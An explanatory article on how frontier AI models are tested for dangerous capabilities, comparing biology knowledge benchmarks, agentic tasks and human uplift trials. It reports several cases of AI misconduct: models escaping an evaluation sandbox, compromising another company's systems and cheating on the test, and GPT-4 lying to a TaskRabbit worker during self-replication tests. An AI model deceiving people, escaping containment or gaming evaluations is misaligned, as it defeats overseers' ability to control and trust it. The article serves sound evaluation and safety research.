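# Testing frontier AI models for dangerous autonomous capabilities: how agentic tests complement knowledge benchmarks

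## What are knowledge benchmarks and agentic tests of dangerous capability?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test AI models for abilities that could enable large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests, often before a developer releases a new model, and use the results to judge what safeguards the model needs. The two main kinds are knowledge benchmarks and agentic tests. A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually multiple-choice or short-answer, about a hazardous field. An agentic test gives a model tools and a goal, lets it work through many steps, and scores the result.

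### Who causes the harm, and how

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could enable large-scale harm, either because people misuse it or because the model takes harmful actions itself. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of this scale. Carter Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, that a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. By this standard, the ability to explain uranium enrichment very well may not be dangerous, because the user would still have no centrifuges.

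Evaluators need a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and with which resources. The same AI model can pose little risk when a novice uses it and much more in a well-equipped laboratory that lacks one piece of expertise. The relevant measure in both cases is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already had, including internet search. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security around any model that gives an amateur substantial help in making a pathogen.

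An AI model can cause harm in two ways. A person can misuse it, as when a criminal asks for working attack code and gets it, or the model can act on its own in ways its developers and users did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Some developers now report on both kinds of harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection's report on its first open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), has sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber offence, and another on loss of control.

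The two routes make different demands on a model. A human misuser can supply hands, money, a laboratory and judgement, and may need only one piece of knowledge from the model. A model acting alone has to do everything itself or recruit someone who will. The routes overlap because an unskilled attacker who gives a model the whole job also depends on what it can finish. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals nobody gave it. Researchers use separate alignment evaluations to study whether a model is inclined to cause harm.

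### Cloning a gene, as a question and as a job

Both kinds of test can cover gene cloning, which is harmless and routine. A biologist assembles pieces of DNA, joins them into a carrier (usually a small ring of DNA called a plasmid), puts the result into a host organism and screens for the correct copies. *Aviary* (2024), a paper on training AI agents for scientific work, notes that biologists usually plan these steps with specialised software and databases of parts they can buy.

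A knowledge benchmark might approach the subject with a question like this one, invented here for illustration:

> A researcher cuts a plasmid with one enzyme, leaving two matching ends, and tries to insert a gene. Most of the resulting colonies carry the plasmid without the gene. What would have helped most? (A) Sequencing the gene beforehand. (B) Removing the phosphate groups from the plasmid's cut ends. (C) Growing the colonies for longer. (D) Storing the plasmid at a lower temperature.

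The answer is B, because without those phosphates the plasmid's two ends cannot rejoin. The model picks a letter, a program compares it with the answer key, and the score is the share of questions answered correctly. Random guessing scores about 25%. This kind of test is cheap to run and easy to repeat.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have passed human level on the multiple-choice cloning questions of an earlier benchmark, LAB-Bench, though that human comparison came with caveats. Each of those questions covered one narrow aspect of a cloning project. In LABBench2, the model has to write the complete protocol, including reagents, and software checks whether it would work.

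To take on a whole job, a model has to run as an agent, which means it is connected to tools and run in a loop where it acts, sees what happened and acts again. The software that supplies the tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks* (LMA stands for language-model agent), an early report by the evaluation group METR, describes the group's own setup. The scaffold sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the types of action available. The model then chooses one action at a time and sees each result, while a human overseer watches and can step in.

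*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) includes a cloning task that uses a low-cost laboratory robot that moves small volumes of liquid. The agent must write a Python script that makes the robot perform Gibson assembly, a standard method for joining several DNA fragments. It has a code shell, biology software, web search and the vendor's simulator, which it can use to test the script before submitting it. A grading program checks whether the script runs and whether the reagents, DNA volumes and incubation are correct, with partial credit for each criterion.

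Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored a perfect 1.00 on this task, averaged over ten runs. Evaluators interpret such scores by comparing them with a human baseline, the score of qualified people on the same task. Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, at least a year of cloning or other molecular biology and two years of Python, and gave them up to five hours. The nine whose work counted on the robot task averaged 0.20. That gap probably overstates the models' lead, because several experts made coding errors and Liu and colleagues suspect that early feedback would have raised their scores.

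Models can underperform for similar reasons. Elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance, can change a result considerably. When Liu and colleagues moved from the simulator to a real robot, they used an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, and had a human assistant feed each error message back to it until the script compiled. All three attempts produced correctly assembled DNA, a higher success rate than in the simulated tests. They guess that the model, when left alone with the simulator, did not always check its own work.

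Agents have earned a perfect score on one robot script for cloning, but they fail most attempts at the much harder tasks in *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026), which are based on laboratory notebooks from users of the software company Benchling. The agent receives a request (such as swapping one fluorescent protein for another), an inventory of up to eight plasmids, and a protocol language with 42 operations. To pass, it must write a protocol that a simulator can execute and that yields a single product matching a hidden target sequence. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, passed on 27.0% of attempts.

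Agents repeatedly made the error in the invented question above. They joined plasmids with matching ends without first removing the phosphates, and the plasmids closed up again or stuck to each other. Sivakumar and colleagues concluded that agents rarely failed because they lacked basic knowledge. They based this on reading failed attempts, many of which contained a lot of correct work, and did not test the agents' knowledge separately.

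### Studies that score people

Human uplift studies are a third kind of evidence. They measure what a person gains from using a model, which neither knowledge benchmarks nor agentic tests do. Researchers give some participants a model and others only the tools they would otherwise have, set everyone the same task, and score each person's performance. In 2023, OpenAI's testers made an informal comparison of this sort for GPT-4. They put a set of weapons-related questions to the model and to ordinary search engines, and found that the model shortened the research, in some cases by several hours.

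CSIS reports two more formal studies with quite different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are successes divided by failures, so if one person in ten succeeded without the model, roughly one in three would succeed with it. The other study, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. These findings are compatible, since writing a protocol is much easier than carrying one out in a laboratory. The trial is also more than a year old and the field changes quickly, so it is weak evidence of what people could do with the models of late 2026.

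A human baseline cannot replace an uplift study. Liu and colleagues compared unaided experts with a model working alone, so their comparison does not cover a person working with the model, which is the case that matters most for misuse.

### The first outside test and the list of nine

The first entry on METR's public list of model evaluations, dated March 17, 2023, covers GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR was then a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the GPT-4 part of the work. ARC wanted to know whether the model could replicate itself and acquire resources without human help. It put GPT-4 into a simple loop that let the model run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further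 copies and make itself harder to stop.

The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding traces on its current server. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Overall, ARC found the model ineffective at replicating on its own. The finding was preliminary because ARC had only early versions of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune them. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need both the final version and fine-tuning.

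Two months later, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities listed nine dangerous capabilities that such tests should look for. They said the list was not exhaustive.

| Capability | What it could include |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, evading detection |
| Deception | Constructing believable lies and keeping them consistent |
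| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting people's beliefs, getting them to act against their inclinations |
| Political strategy | Planning how an actor could gain and use political influence |
| Weapons acquisition | Getting hold of existing weapons, or helping to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles |
| AI development | Building new AI systems or adapting existing ones for dangerous uses |
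| Situational awareness | Telling apart training, evaluation and real use |
| Self-proliferation | Escaping its local environment, earning money, running further AI systems |

The list includes very different kinds of abilities. A model could qualify under weapons acquisition just by giving usable instructions, which is largely a matter of knowledge, while self-proliferation requires completing a long chain of actions. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities but did not say which combinations would be worst.

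Both documents are now dated. Shevlane and colleagues called the supply of outside auditors under-developed, but METR alone now lists fifteen evaluation reports, the latest on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The models have changed even more. The newsletter Understanding AI summarises METR's estimates that GPT-4 could complete programming tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, could complete tasks that take about 12 hours.

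### What a model knows and what it can finish alone

Knowledge benchmarks measure what a model knows, while agentic tests measure which tasks it can complete on its own. How well a model does on one does not determine how well it does on the other.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored fairly high on tests of knowledge and very low on tests of autonomy. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it answered 61% of OpenAI's multiple-choice interview questions correctly when evaluators took the consensus of 32 tries. On tasks that tested whether it could replicate itself and acquire resources, it scored 0% across 100 trials, although it completed some of the substeps. The gap was even wider for GPT-4, which placed in the top one percent on a semifinal exam of the USA Biology Olympiad, while the early versions that ARC tested could not sustain themselves on a server. These results illustrate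 the gap between answering questions and completing autonomous tasks, but they don't measure hazardous knowledge, because none of the exams covered weapons or pathogens.

The opposite profile is harder to document for a whole model, but it appears within single tasks, because an agent can look up or test what it does not know. Laurent and colleagues found that tools substantially raised scores on questions about DNA sequences and evened out the differences between models. In the robot experiment by Liu and colleagues, o4-mini-high's biology was sound, but when it worked from memory it often got the names of the laboratory plates and the commands for the robot's gripper wrong. It would have done badly on a closed-book quiz on those names, yet it consistently corrected the script after reading the error message once, and the DNA came out right all three times.

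## What do knowledge benchmarks show about danger, and where do they stop?

AI developers have relied mainly on three public question sets to report what their models know about dangerous biology: the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and parts of LAB-Bench. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the safety reports of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* and found these three more often than any other public benchmark. At the time, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

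### WMDP: asking about the neighbouring facts

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 4,157 four-option questions, with 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The sets in common use are smaller (Ho and Berg count 1,273 biology questions and 408 on chemistry). Academics and technical consultants started from a threat model for each field and wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know at each stage. For a cyberattack, the stages are gathering information about the target, finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

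A public list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or is one component of them. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, two more experts cross-checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls.

The design works only if a model's score on the publishable questions tracks its knowledge of the unpublishable ones. Li and colleagues could check this because they had kept private 122 biology questions that they removed as too sensitive. Two open models scored about the same on these as on the public questions. This is decent evidence that public scores work as a proxy, but it comes from only two models, and the private questions are also multiple-choice.

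WMDP has a second use, which is to test whether developers can remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model. Researchers call this unlearning. The method that Li and colleagues propose, CUT, trains the model further with two aims at once:

> total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Training minimizes the total loss. The forget loss is small when the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) on hazardous text resemble those of a novice. The retain loss is small when its activations on ordinary text stay as they were, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. To find the "novice" direction, Li and colleagues compared the activations for a prompt that describes the model as a novice in some subject with those for a prompt that describes it as an expert.

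On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, CUT reduced the WMDP biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's overall score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its score on MMLU's ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. In a separate experiment on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, further training restored the lost knowledge, so the method offers little protection once a developer has released a model's weights. Unlearning researchers still use WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, compares unlearning methods on its biology and cybersecurity questions.

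### VCT: what went wrong in the virology lab?

In 2025, Götting and colleagues published VCT, which belongs to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models for developers. The test's 322 questions cover practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as isolating a virus, growing cells or working out why an experiment failed, and some require the model to read an image. SecureBio picked methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, and left out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous. According to Ho and Berg, the writers wanted questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and seldom write down.

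Each question in the benchmark's standard format lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about one time in sixteen and a ten-statement question right about one time in a thousand. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

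In April 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), beating every expert who had taken it. SecureBio had seen only one other model do that, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open models are at a similar level. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection ran several SecureBio tests on 13 open models, including its own, and the best VCT score was 56.4%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Reflection used a revised version of VCT from July 2026 and left out the questions with images.

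| SecureBio test | What it covers | Expert reference | Best open model (Reflection's runs) | Pre-release GPT-5.5 (SecureBio's runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 21.1% (text only) | 56.4% (text only) | 52.0% (with images) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 33% | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of high concern | 31% | 61% | 64.7% |
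| World-Class Biology | Rare expert knowledge, free-form answers | 14% | 47.9% | 53.2% |

The experts often answered only some of the questions. In several cases these were matched to their own field, which should have helped them. The models still scored far higher on all four tests.

### LAB-Bench and the question of saturation

LAB-Bench, from 2024, covers everyday biology research: finding results in papers, reading figures and tables, searching databases, handling DNA sequences, planning cloning experiments and troubleshooting protocols. Its makers did not design it to measure danger. Ho and Berg are particularly doubtful about the protocol questions, in which the model must spot an error inserted into a published protocol. A real attacker could download the correct version. They consider VCT much more informative about biological risk than either LAB-Bench or WMDP, whose questions often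 reminded them of a science quiz.

In June 2025 Ho and Berg judged WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, meaning the best models scored so high that the tests no longer separated them. VCT was the exception. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio evaluator likewise described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated".

The 2026 figures for WMDP are less clear-cut. On the chemistry questions, the open models in Reflection's comparison scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, so even the best model had room to improve. GPT-4 had scored 59.7% in 2024. Reflection's method probably lowered the scores, because its program took whichever of the four letters the model assigned the highest probability, which gave the model no chance to reason before answering. Whether WMDP looks saturated therefore depends partly on how the evaluator runs it.

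The best VCT scores are only a little above 50%, so the test isn't saturated in the usual sense, but it has little room left for comparing models with human experts. Once a model beats every expert who took the test, there is no human score against which to judge a further rise from 52% to 70%. Tests can also stop distinguishing the top models well before any of them gets close to 100%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the top five open models all scored between 60% and 61%. SecureBio now publishes its scores on a public dashboard, partly to detect when a test saturates.

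### What the scores are good for

Knowledge benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat once somebody has paid for the questions. Reflection ran four SecureBio knowledge tests three times each on 13 models, producing nearly 20,000 answers, and a program could check most of them against a key. Ho and Berg point out that benchmarks are the only kind of biological risk test whose results are easy to compare over time and between companies. Developers publish so little about most of their other tests that outsiders cannot tell what a score means.

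The scores also give early warning. On most public biology benchmarks, models were below the expert baseline in early 2023 and clearly above it by mid-2025. Anyone following those scores knew that the models' knowledge was improving quickly, long before a laboratory study could have measured the effect on people. Li and colleagues suggest using WMDP in this way, with biosecurity experts examining a model more closely if it scores above some threshold.

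Low scores on knowledge benchmarks are easier to interpret than high ones. A model that does badly on WMDP probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, and Ho and Berg also take poor results on these benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk. A high score doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous, because the model may still fail at everything else the attack requires.

A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer correctly and the grading worked. When SecureBio tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the model refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. An evaluator who counted refusals as wrong answers would have concluded that it knew almost nothing about the subject. Reflection ran into a grading problem. Its instructions used a dollar sign to mark where the answer should go, and some models copied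 the sign into their answers. The grading program treated those answers as missing, so Reflection had to remove the sign before grading. A low score is also less reassuring for open models, because someone who downloads the weights may be able to train missing knowledge back in.

### What a question leaves out

On a multiple-choice test, the model only has to recognise the right answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has memorised a fact may do as well on a question as one that understands it, and they based many of the biology questions on open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. When Laurent and colleagues replaced LAB-Bench with LABBench2, they mostly asked for open answers and often made the model find the relevant paper or file itself. Accuracy dropped by 26% to 46%, depending on the model and task. Both the new format and harder material contributed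 to the drop, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. GPT-5.5 still scored 53.2% on World-Class Biology, which also asks for free-form answers, so the best models can evidently do more than pick from a list.

Each question also stands alone. Before a VCT question reaches the model, an expert has already noticed that an experiment went wrong, described the problem in the correct terms and listed possible explanations. In a laboratory, the person at the bench has to do all this, then choose a remedy, try it, and start again if it fails. Li and colleagues make a similar point about WMDP: a model may know all the separate facts and still be unable to combine them in the right sequence. The tests don't usually provide tools either. Beam narrowly came first among the 13 open models on the Human Pathogen questions but eleventh on two DNA-design tasks from ABC-Bench, where it had to work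 as an agent.

VCT covers some tacit knowledge, including what can be learned from an image, but no written test can check hands-on skill, such as whether someone can keep cells alive for three weeks without contaminating them. Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons consider this skill very important. Ho and Berg think they may overstate it, because virologists discussing the obstacles to making a virus don't usually rank manual skill first. They also mention equipment and laboratory access, which are expensive and hard to obtain without attracting attention. Ho and Berg concluded that settling the argument would at least require physical trials.

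### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, the one with 153 participants that CSIS cites. Between June and August 2025, people with very little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. After all participants had four hours of training in using AI, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

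The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble two plasmids, produce a virus commonly used to carry genes in medical research, and measure RNA. They received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling the plasmids and producing the virus.

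Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). No individual task showed a significant difference either, although the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, that gap was larger and statistically significant.

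Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after the fact. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from AI lowering the success rate to more than doubling it. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. When the researchers divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps, they found that a larger share of the AI group had got that far at 21 of them.

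The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out a meaningful benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled estimate is more informative and makes a very large average effect unlikely for these models and users, but it deserves less weight than a result planned in advance.

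### From a test score to a person's success

Hong and colleagues selected the models partly for their scores on VCT and on LAB-Bench-style protocol and cloning questions. Despite those scores, novices using the models in the summer of 2025 fell far short of doing an expert's work. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected most novices to fail, but still overestimated both how many would complete the core tasks and how much AI would help. They predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish.

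Hong and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. First, experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the cloning task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right materials about equally often. Second, the participants may not have used the models effectively. Some barely used them, and 40% never uploaded an image. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use alone probably would not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe.

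Hands-on skill was less of an obstacle than expected for at least one task. More than half of the internet group grew cells through three rounds, which people usually learn to do from a mentor. But fewer people than expected assembled the plasmids and produced the virus.

Knowledge scores may still help predict uplift. Everyone in the AI group had access to the same selection of models, so the trial did not test whether people do better with a higher-scoring model. It also included no experienced biologists, who might benefit more because they can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues made the work easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. But a determined attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks. The researchers caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

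In 2026, Reflection ran a small trial with newer models and no laboratory work. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, another open model. Both models score above 50% on the text-only VCT questions, more than twice the expert average, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total.

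Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. Such a small trial cannot support that conclusion, especially without a group that used only the internet. A single capable person could also be enough to cause harm, so the median participant is not the main concern with misuse, and a trial with ten people per group provides very little evidence of how common such capable people are. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

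## What does an agentic test reveal that a knowledge benchmark misses?

An agentic test can reveal whether a model finishes a piece of work: whether it plans the steps, uses the tools it has, and notices and repairs its own mistakes. The case for running such tests alongside knowledge benchmarks rests on three claims:

1. Large-scale harm takes a chain of steps, and a failure at one step can stop the whole attempt.
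2. An agent working alone gets through a long chain only if it can plan, use tools and correct errors.
3. Knowledge benchmarks hardly test those skills.

If all three hold, a high knowledge score isn't enough to tell whether the model could do the work itself. Biology is a good field for checking them because researchers there have given models both questions and tasks on closely related subjects.

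### Ten steps at 90%

Biology projects tend to involve a chain of steps. In the novice trial, far more participants grew cells than completed all three core tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes how agents may come to coordinate several biological software tools in one project, covering scientific reasoning, experiment planning and laboratory automation. Real projects are less rigid than a chain, though, because there is often more than one way to reach a result, and a person can take over a step that the model cannot do.

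Some simple arithmetic explains why long chains are hard. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent completes each one 90% of the time, whatever happened before. Its chance of finishing the job is

> 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35%. At 99% per step, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

An agent can make that improvement without learning anything new. If it notices each failure and retries the step once, again with a 90% chance of success, the step fails only when both tries fail. That happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time, so each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job 90% of the time.

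An agent must notice a failure before it can retry the step. Suppose each attempt succeeds 90% of the time and the agent retries once when it notices a failure. If it catches only half of its failures, each step succeeds with probability 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.945, and the chance of finishing ten steps is 57%. The effect of missed failures grows with the length of the job.

| How the agent handles each step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
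|---|---|---|
| 90% success, no second try | 35% | 0.5% |
| 90% success, one retry after half of the failures | 57% | 6% |
| 90% success, one retry after every failure | 90% | 61% |

The calculation also assumes that the second try is independent of the first. An agent that fails because it has a fact wrong will probably fail the same way again, unless an error message or a web search corrects it. And an early mistake can ruin later steps without producing a visible error.

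A model's success rate at a task can't be inferred from its score on a knowledge benchmark. A model that answers 90% of the questions about a technique might carry it out successfully 99% of the time, because it can look up what it doesn't know, or 20% of the time, because it mishandles the software.

### ABC-Bench: three jobs and 175 hours of expert work

Liu and colleagues built ABC-Bench around such a chain. Its three tasks correspond to steps on a possible route to obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence. In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a commercial supplier could make and would join into a longer sequence. This is ordinary work in molecular biology. Screening Evasion, whose prompt Liu and colleagues have withheld, tests whether the agent could get past the checks suppliers run to catch dangerous orders. In Liquid Handling Robot, the agent writes the script that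 makes a robot assemble DNA.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited these tasks in their 2025 safety reports, before the benchmark was published in June 2026. Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. For comparison, they paid experts $200 per finished task and collected 175 hours of their work.

| Model | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
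| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71* | refused over 90% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70* | refused all | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00* | refused all | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | refused all | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Experts (average) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

*The model refused more than half of its attempts, and the score covers only the rest.

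On each task, every model with a usable score beat the median expert. The models did best on tasks for which good instructions exist. Textbooks and papers explain how to assemble DNA, and the robot's manufacturer documents its programming commands. The screening task has no published protocol, and three of the four models that attempted it did worse there than on either of the other tasks. The experts scored about the same on the screening and robot tasks, so the screening task wasn't simply harder for everyone. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are weaker at applying their knowledge creatively to new problems. That may be right, but the conclusion is based on four models, which don't include the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI.

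Those models refused even though Liu and colleagues had worded the prompt to hide its purpose. The refusals are evidence about the models' safeguards but don't show whether the models could do the task. Refusals also affect the other scores. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect average on Fragment Design because Liu and colleagues excluded its refusals, and it would have scored below 0.5 if they had counted each one as zero.

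The comparison with experts is weaker than it looks in the table. The expert averages are based on only 12 people for Fragment Design, 13 for Screening Evasion and 9 for the robot task. On Fragment Design, the published average and percentiles imply that seven experts scored zero, four scored 0.75 and one got full marks, so the average of 0.33 was not a typical score. Kimi K2.5 outscored only the seven experts who scored zero.

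The format probably held the experts back because they had to write code. Biologists normally design DNA fragments by hand or in a dedicated program. The five-hour limit may also have stopped some of them, since the 175 hours average roughly five per submission. Liu and colleagues suggest letting experts use their usual tools in future. For now, ABC-Bench is good evidence that agents can do these tasks on a computer, but much weaker evidence that they do them better than specialists.

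A model's three scores are averages of partial credit, not success rates, so they can't be multiplied to estimate its chance of completing the whole route. Over ten runs, a score of 0.9 could mean nine perfect runs and one complete failure, or ten runs that each missed a requirement, in which case none of them might work. Agents also attempt each task separately, so a mistake in one cannot affect the next, and Liu and colleagues note that the benchmark leaves out other steps on the route.

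In the June 2025 laboratory test described in SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, o4-mini-high worked out the volumes of liquid from the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit, webcam pictures of the robot's deck, and the location and concentration of the DNA. All three runs succeeded, but a method that works only half the time would succeed three times in a row with a probability of one in eight, so three runs cannot establish a high success rate. The test was also an easy case because it used the kit's own test DNA.

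The experiment is more informative about error correction. The human assistant returned every error message, so the model always had that feedback and another try. In the simulator, the model had to arrange this for itself.

### Choosing a biological tool and operating it

ABC-Bench has no question set of its own, so it cannot show how much of an agent's success or failure comes from knowledge. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, written for the research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) gave seven models both questions and practical tasks on software that predicts how proteins behave or designs new ones. Such software normally takes expertise to use, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents could let novices use it and experts test far more designs. In 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework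 in Practice* left the use of biological tools out of its risk assessment because there were no standard benchmarks for it.

Seven models with web access had to identify the right tool for a given purpose. One set of questions named the function directly, such as designing a protein, and the other described a biological project in which the model had to work out what it needed. Each set came in multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Many models scored at or near 80% on the direct questions in both formats, but all seven did worse on the projects. Refusals do not explain the drop, because it also occurred in models that answered nearly every question.

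In the practical part, agents had to navigate a tool's code, identify the information they needed and carry out basic operations. One tool predicts which changes help a virus escape the immune system, and the other designs proteins. Agents could operate both, but most could not do so every time, and their reliability depended on the protein. When they failed, it was often because they mishandled data or made errors while running the software on their own.

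Both parts of the study suggest that agents can get started with these tools, and in both, closed models often declined when the subject looked risky. But the scores on the direct questions alone would have overstated what the agents could do reliably. The project questions gave a more accurate picture, since choosing a tool for a particular project takes some planning. The claim that knowledge benchmarks hardly test skills like planning is therefore too strong for well-written scenario questions, though even those cannot show whether an agent will load the wrong data halfway through a task.

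Lee and colleagues also varied how much biology they put in the instructions, to imitate users with different levels of expertise. If missing knowledge had been the agents' main problem, adding this information should have helped consistently. It generally helped when the agents used the design tool on a harmless fluorescent protein. On an influenza protein, many models appeared to do worse with more information, probably because it did not address the errors they were making.

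This is better evidence than Sivakumar and colleagues had for their similar conclusion about cloning. They relied on reading failed attempts, while Lee and colleagues changed the information and compared the results. Lee and colleagues may have left out facts the agents needed, so the result doesn't rule out gaps in knowledge, but it makes it unlikely that more biological knowledge alone would have fixed most of the failures.

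### One model, alone and inside an agent

*BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) tested Biomni-R0, a biomedical model, on the same WMDP biology and chemistry questions with and without an agent scaffold. The model answered 74.6% correctly on its own and 78.5% inside Biomni-A1, an agent that plans its work and can search the web.

The small net gain combines larger changes in both directions. The agent corrected nearly half of the answers that the model alone had got wrong, or about 12 in every 100 questions. Since the total rose by only about 4, the agent must also have got about 8 wrong that the model alone had answered correctly. A knowledge score therefore depends partly on the scaffold used in the test, which can make answers worse as well as better.

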